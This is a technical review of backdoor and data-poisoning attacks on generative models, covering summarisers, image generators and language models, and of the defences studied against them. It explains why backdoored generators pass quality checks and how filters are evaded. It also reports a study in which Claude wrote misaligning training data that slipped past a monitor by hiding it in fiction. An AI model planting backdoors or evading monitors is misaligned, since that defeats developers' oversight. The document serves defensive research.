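Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no method can detect every backdoor without assumptions, because a trigger may be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature of the data. They added hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels correct. The network then tended to classify anything wearing a hat as a cat. They also found that a tennis ball works as a trigger even in the unaltered dataset. By the same reasoning, favourable summaries about a company could be an attack, or could come from a publisher that likes the company.

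Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming instead that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, meaning the one for which an additional training example changes the model's predictions most. This assumption suits an attack that forces a label, but it seems less likely to hold for a slight change of tone, because a summary's wording also depends on many other things.

### Separating the causes

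The rival explanation does not account for every failure. Rubel and colleagues' attacks on code models had a definite trigger, but spectral signatures still failed once the poisoned files were no longer near-copies. Hayase and colleagues' attacks had both a trigger and wrong labels, but the filter still failed at low poison rates.

Some direct evidence also counts against the conflict argument. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's backdoor that only added a word to a method's name was almost as easy to detect as the one that replaced the whole name. At a poison rate of 5%, with the better kind of vector for each attack, recall was at most 3 percentage points lower for the added word. The comparison is imperfect because a name with an extra word is still wrong, whereas a positive summary may be acceptable. The inserted code may also have been conspicuous enough to reveal the poison regardless of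 the hidden goal.

A better experiment would vary the trigger and the hidden goal separately. Researchers could poison one summariser's training data in four ways, pairing each of two triggers (an inserted phrase or a naturally occurring name) with each of two targets (a fixed sentence or an accurate but positive summary). The articles, poison rate and activation vectors would otherwise be the same. If recall fell only when the target was a positive summary, this would support the conflict argument. If it fell only when the trigger was a natural name, the rival explanation would be more convincing.

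The effect of losing labels is easier to test. Researchers could repeat Tran and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments and score all the images together instead of one label at a time. The network, trigger and wrong labels would stay the same, so any fall in recall would come from the pooling. They could also group a generator's training examples by topic before scoring them and see whether this restores some of the signal.

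Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have already made a dataset that would suit part of the larger experiment. They used a backdoored model to write 79,960 positive summaries and added them to 204,045 ordinary training examples. A new summariser trained on the mixture produced positive summaries for 53.7% of triggered articles, compared with 41.2% for a clean model. The poison rate was 28%, so ε(1 − ε) was about 0.20, close to its maximum of 0.25. If spectral signatures failed on this dataset, the cause could not be too little poison.

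## Why does a backdoored generator pass validation checks?

Before accepting a generator, a developer or buyer can score its quality on held-out data, look at sample outputs, inspect its weights and architecture, and screen its training data. Each check can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor changes what that check measures.

Rawat and colleagues tried several of these checks on the same backdoored models, which turn random noise into images or sound. They assume the defender has the whole model but lacks the resources to train one and does not know the trigger. The attacker has to meet two conditions, which they call target fidelity (trigger noise produces the target) and attack stealth (ordinary noise produces normal samples). Stealth is also what an honest developer wants from the model, so an attacker who achieves it automatically gets good quality scores.

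### Quality scores

FID, the usual score for image generators, passes real and generated images through an image-recognition network and compares the resulting feature vectors. If μ₁ and Σ₁ are the average and covariance for the real images, and μ₂ and Σ₂ those for the generated ones, then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A hidden goal has to shift these averages and covariances to affect the score. Suppose that one generated image in a million is the attacker's target, and that its features lie 20 standard deviations from the normal average. The average then moves by 0.00002 standard deviations, and the variance in that direction rises by 0.04%. Neither change would be noticeable, and an evaluator who generated only 10,000 images would probably never draw the target at all.

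Rawat and colleagues backdoored generators to produce a cartoon devil's face, which looks nothing like the training images. In one attack they retrained a clean generator to produce the face for a single noise vector and keep its other outputs unchanged. In another they froze the original weights and added new neurons to produce the face. On CIFAR-10 the clean generator had an FID of 51.4, compared with 51.5 after retraining and 51.6 after adding neurons. On MNIST both backdoored generators scored slightly better than the clean one.

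Diffusion models give similar results. In *TEMPO-Diffusion* (2026), the backdoors had a negligible effect on FID in every case. Accuracy was just as uninformative in the paper's downstream classification tests. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, the backdoor raised the attack success rate from 11.6% to 90.6% but reduced accuracy on clean images only slightly, from 84.1% to 82.7%.

*Tuning Just Enough* (2026) tested backdoors in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion 3, a text-to-image model. FID was slightly worse (higher) than for the clean model. The increase was largest for attacks that replaced the whole picture and smaller for those that made local or stylistic changes, so the subtler attacks were also harder to notice. On clean prompts, the backdoored models' CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt by comparing their vectors, ranged from 13.8 to 15.8, compared with 15.03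 for the clean model.

Models that restore or translate an input have a further weakness, because their scores average over the whole output. Backdoors lowered the rain remover's PSNR by at most 1.56%. Suppose a traffic light covers 100 of a picture's 350,000 pixels, and changing its colour makes the squared error there 100 times the average. The picture's total error rises by about 3%, which lowers PSNR by 0.12 decibels, even if every test picture contains a red light. Scoring the traffic lights separately would expose the change, but the evaluator would have to know to check them.

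For language models, the LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored* compares poisoned models with controls fine-tuned on clean data. Their accuracy was mostly about the same on Winogrande, HellaSwag and ARC, three tests of common sense and general knowledge. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, the difference ranged from about −7.5 to +10 percentage points. These backdoors did change behaviour without the trigger, but a buyer without a control model cannot tell that a score is five points too high.

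A direct comparison with a clean model is more sensitive. In one metric from the benchmark by Lin and colleagues, the evaluator gives the clean and backdoored models the same prompt and starting noise, then measures how different the two images look. This is useful for research, but a defender with a clean copy would not need the suspect model.

### Sampling and inspecting outputs

A buyer can also generate many samples and look for strange ones. Rawat and colleagues prove, as their Proposition 2, that this must work eventually under four conditions:

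1. The trigger lies within the range of noise that normal sampling can produce.
2. At least some minimum distance separates the attacker's targets from all normal outputs.
3. The generator is continuous, so that a small enough change in the noise makes only a small change in the output.
4. The trigger does produce the target.

Under these conditions, a backdoor can't be perfectly stealthy, because ordinary sampling has a nonzero chance of producing an output outside the normal range. Rawat and colleagues call this chance the *detection probability*. Noise vectors very close to the trigger must produce outputs very close to the target. Although normal sampling has zero probability of drawing the exact trigger, it has a positive probability of drawing a vector from the small region around it.

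The proposition gives no minimum for this probability. Rawat and colleagues illustrate how small it can be with a generator that takes *d* random numbers, each equally likely to be positive or negative. Suppose the trigger's numbers are all positive, and the training was so clumsy that any all-positive input produces something suspicious. The detection probability is still only 2⁻ᵈ, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ for *d* = 128, a common choice.

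It is easy to work out how many samples an inspector would need. If each sample is suspicious with probability *p*, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

when *p* is small, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3. An event with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 samples. The event in the example takes about 10³⁹, and at a billion images a second that would last more than 10²² years.

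By the same rule, an inspector who finds nothing suspicious in a million samples can be 95% confident that *p* is below about three in a million. A service that generates a billion images could still produce up to 3,000 bad ones on average. The bound gives no protection against an attacker who can choose the noise or predict the random number generator. A backdoor with a tiny *p* can also do harm without being triggered, because Rawat and colleagues expect a company to withdraw a model once it learns that the model *could* produce offensive or illegal content.

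They drew a million samples from each generator and recorded the squared distance from the devil's face to the nearest sample. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, along with those of a targeted search for the face. It covers the retrained and expanded generators, one they backdoored while training from scratch, and one made with BAAAN, an earlier attack by other researchers.

| Generator | Nearest of a million samples | Nearest found by targeted search |
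|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,078.2 | 263.19 |
| Retrained | 1,069.1 | 0.0024 |
| Expanded | 1,078.2 | 362.50 |
| Trained from scratch | 857.1 | 0.5112 |
| BAAAN | 337.3 | 0.2179 |

Random sampling revealed nothing about the retrained and expanded generators. The other two attacks left some trace because their nearest samples were noticeably closer to the face than the clean generator's. This test favoured the defender because it measured distance from the real target. An inspector who did not know the target would have to find the odd images among a million. Rawat and colleagues suggest clustering the outputs and inspecting those furthest from any cluster's centre.

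Sampling is even less useful when the backdoor's target output looks normal. Rawat and colleagues give the example of a generator that should produce anonymous records but can also reproduce real people's details. Proposition 2 does not apply here because there is no gap between such targets and normal output.

A spun summariser favours a chosen name, but no single summary looks wrong, so an inspector has to compare how often the summaries are positive. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, 65% of the spun model's summaries were positive, compared with 41% of the clean model's. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, an inspector would need each model to summarise about 65 articles containing the name. If only one article in 10,000 contains it, a random test set would need about 650,000 articles to include 65 that do.

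### Searching for a known target

The targeted search in the table replaces chance with optimisation. The defender picks a random noise vector *z*, computes how the distance between the output and a suspected target would change with each number in *z*, adjusts *z* to reduce the distance, and repeats. The aim is to find

min over *z* of ‖*G*\*(*z*) − *x*‖²,

where *G*\* is the generator under test and *x* is the suspected target. Rawat and colleagues ran the search from five random starting points.

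The search got within 0.0024 of the devil's face for the retrained generator. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so this is practically an exact copy. The closest output it found from the clean generator was 263 away. The result is also conservative because it is for the hardest trigger to find of the several tested.

The search is seriously limited because it used the attacker's actual target image, which a real defender would have to guess. Rawat and colleagues suggest that a defender with no guess could instead look for outputs far from the average training image, but they report no results for this approach.

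The search also missed the expanded generator on CIFAR-10, where its best result was further from the face than its best result on the clean generator. Rawat and colleagues think the separation between the old and new neurons left the search with gradients too close to zero to guide it. They did find the trigger with a modified search that maximised the activity of the added neurons, but this required knowing which neurons had been added. On a much smaller model, a VAE trained on MNIST, the ordinary search exposed the expansion attack too.

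### Weights and architecture

The expansion attack leaves its trace in the model file. To keep the new neurons from interfering with the old ones, Rawat and colleagues set all the connections between the two groups to zero within the expanded layers. If *W* holds the original weights of such a layer and *V* the new ones, the weight matrix has the form

[ *W* 0 ; 0 *V* ],

with the semicolon separating its two rows of blocks. Where the attack doubles a layer's size, half of the matrix consists of zeros. This is unusual for an ordinary trained layer, and it gave the attack away on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures.

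The method failed on StyleGAN, a large face generator. Rawat and colleagues replaced a step that copies the same 512 numbers to 18 places with a full layer that had its own weights. The new layer had no suspicious blocks of zeros. It added 4.7 million parameters, about 18% of the original number, which they judged too few to raise immediate alarm. A defender could notice the extra layer by comparing the file with StyleGAN's published design, but a custom model has no published design to compare against. Size alone is hard to judge because generators for similar tasks can differ tenfold in parameter count.

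Retraining a generator to add a backdoor changes only the values of its weights, so inspecting its architecture won't reveal the backdoor. Rawat and colleagues list other warning signs, such as very large bias values, neurons that stay inactive on normal noise, and operations that block gradients. Each sign indicates a particular way of building a backdoor, so an attacker can avoid it by using a different method.

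Inspecting the structure is still essential because an attacker can put two complete generators in one file, with a switch that selects the second when the trigger appears. This attack is very crude, but the switch makes the model discontinuous, so Proposition 2 does not apply. Every normal sample is exactly what the clean generator would have produced, so no amount of random sampling can detect the attack. Anyone who inspects the sequence of computations will see the switch, but a customer with only API access cannot do so.

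### Combining the inspections

Rawat and colleagues conclude that no single inspection is enough and recommend using several together. The defender should insist on full access to the model, then:

- check the architecture, the number of parameters and the pattern of the weights;
- generate a large number of samples and examine the most unusual;
- search for plausible targets by optimisation, while watching for blocked gradients;
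- secure the random number generator, and question any unusual noise distribution that the supplier prescribes.

A further proposed precaution is to train the model to keep reproducing its own normal outputs, in the hope that it forgets its response to the trigger. This takes advantage of the attacker's stealth, because a stealthy backdoor leaves the model's normal outputs safe to train on.

The combination covers every attack in the study, but only under generous assumptions. Against retraining and the expansion of StyleGAN, it relies on the targeted search, which requires the defender to guess the target. A devil's face or a stop sign is conspicuous, but a defender would have little reason to search for either in particular.

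### Screening the training data

A developer can instead inspect the training examples before using them. Screening their text can reveal a hidden goal only if some example expresses it openly, just as Semgrep found insecure code only until Rubel and colleagues disguised it.

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case. They poisoned a set of ordinary instructions and answers so that a model trained on it would express fondness for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. Before testing any defences, they removed every example that mentioned the subject or seemed to favour it. The attack survived 11 data-level defences, although one was a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random.

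Even an AI judge given a full description of the attack and its subject flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. Another defence, which compared word frequencies with those in a clean version of the same dataset, flagged 4.3% to 5.4%. These rates are similar to the false positive rates on clean data, so both defences performed close to chance. Simpler versions of both had caught every poisoned example in a conventional attack that inserted a strange word.

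The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the chosen subject as its favourite after training on the filtered data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Activation clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
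| Informed AI judge | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Classifier trained on real poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

Paraphrasing cut the rate for Reagan by more than two-thirds, and the classifier eliminated it for Stalin. But no defence worked for all four subjects, and the classifier was trained on the attacker's own poison, which a real defender would not have.

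The rows for the activation filters are weaker evidence than they look. Activation clustering and spectral signatures are designed to find a poisoned minority among clean examples, but Draganov and colleagues' main datasets were entirely poisoned. With ε = 1, the variance from the gap between the two groups, ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², is zero. The filters also used vectors from a general-purpose sentence model, so they could not benefit from the way training amplifies a trigger. The informed judge's failure is stronger evidence, because the judge could check each answer for signs of bias without needing clean examples for comparison.

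Draganov and colleagues also used a half-clean dataset to make a backdoored version of the attack, in which mentioning Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. The backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing. Auditing the trained models worked better, but mainly when there was no trigger. Direct questions about the model's preferences raised suspicion in 100% of evaluations of the plain Reagan attack, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions worked substantially less well on the backdoored models.

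An attacker may also be able to practise getting data past the screen. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning broadly inclined to behave badly. The data also had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data. Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

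The researchers describe the game as deliberately one-sided, since Claude could practise against the monitor, which is only one of Anthropic's defences. The hidden behaviour was also general misalignment rather than a response to a trigger. The result still shows why a screen's recall on a fixed test set can be too optimistic. By the 3/*p* rule, if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of passing, about 300 attempts give an attacker a 95% chance that at least one will. An attacker who learns from each rejection should need fewer. Limiting access to the monitor would help against outsiders but not insiders.

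### Testing a dataset on its own

A cautious developer might train a small model on a suspect dataset and add the data to the main collection only if the model doesn't misbehave. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that this test can miss poison that is harmless by itself but can be activated by clean data.

In the main experiment, each of 5,000 poisoned examples paired a prompt containing the user name "Michael" with a list of numbers. A model instructed to speak German had written the lists, which contained no German. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean number lists written for other users, it answered in German 72.0% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Longer training did not explain the difference, because training on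 the poisoned examples alone for the same number of steps still produced no German.

The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of cheating at tasks, each with a system prompt that asked it only to satisfy the grader. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, compared with 4.3% before training. A model trained on the same number of examples, 80% of them clean, did so 15.7% of the time under that prompt, but only 4.5% of the time under a normal one.

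Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that a model trained on the poison alone cannot tell whether the behaviour goes with the task or the trigger, because the two always occur together. It tends to associate the behaviour with the task, which is the more prominent of the two, and so does not show it in ordinary conversation. Clean examples of the same task rule out that association and leave only the trigger. In their simplified regression model, the share of the behaviour that appears in conversation when the trigger is present is

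*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*nₚ* + *c*/(*a* + *q* · *n꜀*)).

Here *nₚ* and *n꜀* are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* represent the resistance to linking the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500 as illustrative values, *L* is 0.03 when there are 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated (*q* = 0), *L* stays at 0.03.

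The experiments mostly follow this pattern. When general instruction data replaced the clean number lists, the model produced no German, so mixing a suspect dataset with any convenient clean data is not an adequate test either. In the cheating experiment, though, general instructions had a weaker effect, with a rate of 9.7%.

Adding clean data does not always strengthen poison. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the poisoned share of the data, so adding clean data weakened it, while Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data made little difference. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models, fine-tuned on poison they had built themselves, and did not test pretraining. Their results still show that a developer cannot certify a dataset as safe without considering what other data the model will be trained on. Testing a model trained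 on the full mixture would avoid this problem, but in the German experiment such a model still behaved normally on every control prompt, so the evaluator would also have had to try the name Michael.

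## Why do input filters fail on text-to-image models, and what has replaced them?

A company that cannot rule out a backdoor in a model before using it can still screen each prompt at run time with an input filter. This suits people who download large text-to-image models, because it requires no retraining. But filters built for classifiers worked poorly on these models, and most of their replacements examine the model's internal computations rather than the images it generates.

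### Trigger dominance

Input filters for classifiers, such as STRIP, vary an input many times and flag it if the output stays the same. If a defender takes a picture of a stop sign that has the BadNets sticker and blends it with different pictures, the classifier still labels each blend "speed limit". These filters depend on trigger dominance, the assumption that the trigger determines the whole output.

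If the phrase "beautiful dog" makes a backdoored model draw a cat, the prompt "a beautiful dog on a red sofa" produces a cat on a red sofa. When the defender changes "red sofa" to "snowy beach", the cat appears on a snowy beach. The picture changes about as much as it would in a clean model, so the filter passes the prompt. The filter also passes prompts with triggers that stamp a patch in one corner of the picture or turn it black and white.

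The preservation success rate in the benchmark by Lin and colleagues is a direct test of trigger dominance, since it measures how much of the rest of a triggered prompt still appears in the picture. The rate was 5.5% for one version of Rickrolling, an attack in which a look-alike character replaces the whole prompt with another. It was 85.3% for EvilEdit, which edits the model's weights to swap one object for another, and 89.7% and 90.7% for two versions of BadT2I, which trains the model to add a patch or a style. The EvilEdit and BadT2I models rendered 83% to 85% of the details in clean prompts, so their triggered pictures were about as faithful to the rest of the prompt as ordinary ones.

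These averages include triggered prompts on which the backdoor did nothing, which makes weak attacks look better than they are. EvilEdit produced its target only 61% of the time. Such failures cannot explain the patch result, because the patch appeared in 99.6% of triggered pictures.

Computing time is a separate obstacle. Zhai, Li and colleagues point out in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025) that classifier filters need many outputs per input, and a diffusion model takes about 50 denoising steps to make each one. Each image took roughly 7 seconds on their graphics card. At that speed, the 400 blends in Jiang and colleagues' STRIP test would take about 50 minutes.

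### Attention maps and varied prompts

*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first detector for triggered prompts in these models. The detector uses cross-attention, the mechanism through which the prompt steers the picture. At every denoising step, the network computes a map for each token, showing how strongly each region of the picture draws on that token. In a clean prompt, the maps for tokens such as "beach" and "man" differ, but in the triggered prompts that Wang and colleagues examined, the maps for all the tokens had nearly the same structure. They call this assimilation, and suggest that a trigger must suppress the other tokens to force its own content into the picture.

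Their simpler test measures how different the maps are. If *M*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the map for token *i*, averaged over the denoising steps, *M̄* is the average map and *L* is the number of tokens, the score is

*F* = (1/*L*) Σᵢ ‖*M*⁽ⁱ⁾ − *M̄*‖,

and the defender flags any prompt that scores below 2.5. The second test computes how the maps vary together, as a covariance matrix, and passes the result to a linear classifier trained on 3,000 clean and 3,000 triggered prompts. The triggers and targets in the test set were new, but the attack methods were the same, and a real defender might have no triggered examples at all.

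The covariance test had an average F1 of 88.9%, compared with 86.5% for the simpler test. Both averages cover only Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, an attack that trains the denoising network to return a fixed picture. On VillanDiffusion, the simpler test caught 95.8% of triggered prompts with a precision of 66.1%. Since the test set had equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, the simpler test must also have flagged about half of the clean ones.

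T2IShield then tries to find the trigger by cutting a flagged prompt in half, generating a picture from each half and keeping the half whose picture resembles the original. Repeating this narrows the search to one token. The search also depends on trigger dominance, because it assumes that the half containing the trigger still produces the attacker's picture. The defender then edits the model to treat the token as an empty prompt. This cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1%.

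Later tests of the repair disagree about its side effects. Lin and colleagues found that it reduced the success rate of five object-swapping attacks to zero, but accuracy on clean prompts apparently also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. They do not comment on this. In *PEPPER*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured FIDs of 23 to 38 for repaired models on clean captions. A model that ignored its prompts would be unlikely to achieve those scores, so the zeros may come from a fault in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Detection has a clearer limit, since Lin and colleagues saw assimilation in VillanDiffusion but not in EvilEdit, where the maps for different words remained distinct.

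UFID, another early detector, needs only query access. According to *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the defender generates pictures from several variations of a prompt and links every pair in a graph, weighted by similarity. A triggered prompt should give a densely connected graph because its pictures hardly vary. UFID applies STRIP's principle to pictures, and it fails for the same reason when a trigger changes only part of the scene. It is also slow, taking 33 seconds with four pictures per prompt in Zhai and colleagues' tests, and 47 seconds with 15 on the faster card that Wang and colleagues used.

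### NaviT2I: masking one word at a time

Zhai and colleagues looked for a signal that would work even when the trigger controls only part of the picture. They started with neuron coverage, a measure from software testing of the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. They masked one token in a prompt and recorded how much coverage changed at each denoising step, averaging over 500 prompts. They did this for the trigger in triggered prompts, an ordinary word in triggered prompts and an ordinary word in clean prompts.

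In Rickrolling and VillanDiffusion, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt barely changed the network's activity, as trigger dominance predicts. The activity changed more in BadT2I and EvilEdit, so the rest of the prompt still mattered there. In all four, however, masking the trigger had a larger effect than masking an ordinary word. This difference was greatest in the first steps of generation, and smaller for BadT2I and EvilEdit than for the other two.

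A theorem in the same work explains why the early steps matter. Let *n̂*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) be the noise that the model predicts for a noisy picture *x*ₜ under prompt *c*, and let σₜ² be a rescaled measure of how much noise remains. For a well-trained model and any two prompts *c* and *c*′,

‖*n̂*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*) − *n̂*(*x*ₜ, *t*, *c*′)‖ ≤ O((1/α) · exp(−1/(2σₜ²))).

The theorem assumes that a picture never identifies its prompt with certainty, and α measures how far the probabilities of the possible prompts stay from 0 and 1. At the start of generation, the picture is nearly all noise, so most of the information about what the final image should show comes from the prompt. Near the end, the picture already determines what noise to remove. The exponential factor falls from 0.88 at σₜ = 2 to 0.14 at σₜ = 0.5 and about 0.000004 at σₜ = 0.2.

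Because this is an upper limit, it proves that the prompt has little effect late in generation, but not that it has a large effect early. Zhai and colleagues found support for a large early effect by switching between a triggered and a clean prompt partway through a 50-step generation. The final image followed whichever prompt came first, even when that prompt was used for fewer steps.

Their detector, NaviT2I, therefore runs only the first step:

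1. Replace one word of the prompt with a blank token, skipping very common words such as "the". Repeat for every other word, giving *K* masked prompts.
2. Run the first denoising step on the original and on each masked prompt, starting from the same noise.
3. For each masked prompt, measure how much the activations moved. In most layers this is the average absolute difference between activations. In convolutional layers, average over positions in the picture first. Add the results for all layers to get δₖ.
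4. Divide δₖ by the distance between the two prompts' text vectors, *D*ₖ. This gives *V*ₖ = δₖ/*D*ₖ, the internal change relative to the change in meaning.
5. Divide the largest *V*ₖ by the average of the others, leaving out every value at or above the 75th percentile. Flag the prompt if the result is too high.

Suppose six words have values of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 and 9.0. The 75th percentile is about 2.18, so the last two values drop out of the average, which is 1.95. The score is 9.0/1.95, or 4.6. If the largest value were 2.5, as it might be for an unusually vivid word in a clean prompt, the score would be only 1.3.

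To set NaviT2I's cut-off, the defender scores some clean prompts, fits a normal distribution to the scores and sets the cut-off 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. This requires no knowledge of the attack, but if clean scores are normally distributed, about 11.5% of clean prompts will exceed the cut-off. If one prompt in a thousand contained a trigger, fewer than 1% of flagged prompts would contain one, even if NaviT2I caught them all. A higher cut-off would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers.

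Zhai and colleagues tested the detector on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 1,000 captions per attack, half of them triggered. The table gives the AUROC, the percent chance that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing would score 50. The T2IShield column shows results for the covariance test.

| Attack | What the trigger changes | T2IShield | UFID | NaviT2I |
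|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | whole picture | 94.1 | 72.9 | 99.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, one-token trigger | whole picture | 92.6 | 95.7 | 98.9 |
| VillanDiffusion, two-token trigger | whole picture | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| Rickrolling, style version | style | 80.2 | 69.1 | 99.8 |
| BadT2I, one-token trigger | patch | 62.1 | 47.6 | 97.0 |
| BadT2I, sentence trigger | patch | 70.7 | 62.4 | 89.7 |
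| Personalisation attack | one object | 68.5 | 64.0 | 99.8 |
| EvilEdit | one object | 57.8 | 42.7 | 85.5 |
| Average | | 78.0 | 69.3 | 96.3 |

The older detectors do well in the first three rows and much worse in the rows below, where trigger dominance fails. NaviT2I beat the better of them by 18 points on average. Its accuracy at the chosen cut-off was 89.3%, a lead of almost 22 points.

The detector also needs little compute for most prompts. A typical caption in the test had six words to mask, so the detector ran seven denoising steps, which is 14% of a 50-step generation or 7% of a 100-step one. Detection took 1.2 seconds, compared with 7.4 for T2IShield, which has to generate the picture first. Longer prompts need more compute, and the longest ones the model accepts need about as much as generating a picture.

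The method also worked on Stable Diffusion v3.5, which has a different architecture, though less well. Its AUROC was 99.9 on Rickrolling's whole-picture version but 82.8 on the style version. UFID was close to guessing on both, and T2IShield could not run because it needs a kind of attention map that the newer architecture does not produce.

### Later detectors and conflicting tests

In 2025, the T2IShield group introduced dynamic attention analysis, which tracks how attention maps change during generation instead of averaging them. It focuses on the marker that ends every prompt, whose vector summarises the words before it. Wang and colleagues found that in the early steps, the marker's map changes faster than the average map for clean prompts, but usually more slowly for triggered ones. The simpler of their two detectors adds up this difference over a few steps. The other treats the maps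 as a network of interacting parts and solves a differential equation for how they evolve. Both finish within about six steps and take less than half a second.

The second version had the best average results in their tests, with an AUROC of 87.7 and an F1 of 79.5%. Its F1 was 99.0% for Rickrolling and 96.5% for VillanDiffusion, but only 74.8% for EvilEdit, 66.7% for an attack called IBA and 60.5% for BadT2I. On a test set where half the prompts contain triggers, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 66.7%. The detector did no better than this on IBA and BadT2I, even though its cut-off came from training on other backdoors made with the same five methods.

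IBA was designed in response to this work. Its trigger is a sentence structure instead of a word, and its training penalises the internal traces that earlier detectors relied on. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector called SET against five attacks, including IBA.

SET disturbs the model instead of the prompt. Cross-attention normally computes softmax(*S*)*V*, where *S* scores how relevant each token is to each part of the picture and *V* holds the tokens' content. SET computes

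*R*^λ = softmax(λ*S*)*V*

for five values of λ from 0.2 to 20. Small values spread attention evenly over the tokens, and large ones concentrate it on the highest-scoring token. The defender measures how far each result moves from the normal one (λ = 1) during the first five steps. A small network trained on 1,000 clean prompts then learns a region that contains most of their measurements, and SET flags any prompt that falls outside it.

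Li and colleagues prove that for λ close to 1 the average shift is Γ(λ − 1)², plus smaller terms, where the constant Γ depends on whether the prompts are clean or triggered. If the two constants differ, so do the average shifts. But they assume that the constants differ without showing why, and a difference between averages does not guarantee that individual prompts can be told apart. SET also uses values of λ far from 1. The case for the method is therefore mainly experimental.

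The next table puts those results beside the 2025 tests. All figures are AUROCs, and "dynamic attention" is the second version described above.

| Detector | Tested by | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFID | Wang and colleagues | 98.3 | 99.4 | 70.1 | 53.1 | 65.6 |
| UFID | Li and colleagues | 37.4 | 99.9 | 28.7 | 49.0 | 13.7 |
| T2IShield, covariance | Wang and colleagues | 99.6 | 95.8 | 50.3 | 64.5 | 81.5 |
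| T2IShield, covariance | Li and colleagues | 99.9 | 96.1 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 5.5 |
| Dynamic attention | Wang and colleagues | 99.8 | 99.5 | 61.3 | 80.2 | 97.5 |
| Dynamic attention | Li and colleagues | 96.0 | 82.0 | 97.3 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| NaviT2I | Li and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.5 | 99.9 | 70.8 | 54.9 |
| SET | Li and colleagues | 99.6 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 83.4 | 92.9 |

The same detector can get very different scores for what is nominally the same attack. T2IShield was no better than guessing on BadT2I in one test and nearly perfect in the other. This may be partly because BadT2I covers several hidden goals, and Wang and colleagues used the version that inserts an object, while Zhai and colleagues used the patch version. On IBA, T2IShield's score fell from 81.5 to 5.5. A score that far below 50 means the detector almost always rated triggered prompts as less suspicious than clean ones. Reversing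 its scores would separate the two well, but a defender without triggered examples would not know to do this.

SET has the best average AUROC, 95.1, but it can rank prompts well and still misjudge which to block. On IBA, its AUROC was 92.9 but its accuracy was only 64.9%, because the learned boundary was in the wrong place. SET is also sensitive to its settings. Its average AUROC fell to 44.5 with 1,200 clean prompts instead of 1,000, to 61.8 with 800, and to 68.3 with seven denoising steps instead of five. A defender with no triggered prompts to test on could not tell which settings worked.

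The EvilEdit comparison was also easier than it should have been. Li and colleagues chose clean prompts at random from a caption collection but took triggered prompts from captions that mentioned cats, so a detector could have improved its score by recognising cats. Zhai and colleagues avoided this by using cat captions for both.

A still newer approach tries to learn what normal generation looks like without first specifying how a backdoor should differ. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*. The defender summarises each denoising step with measurements of the attention maps, the partly formed picture and the predicted noise. These include how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the picture contains. A network trained only on clean prompts predicts how the measurements will change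 by the next step. The defender treats a prompt as suspicious if the prediction errors are large over any short run of steps. The defender can then swap each word in turn for one with little meaning and see which swap reduces the error most.

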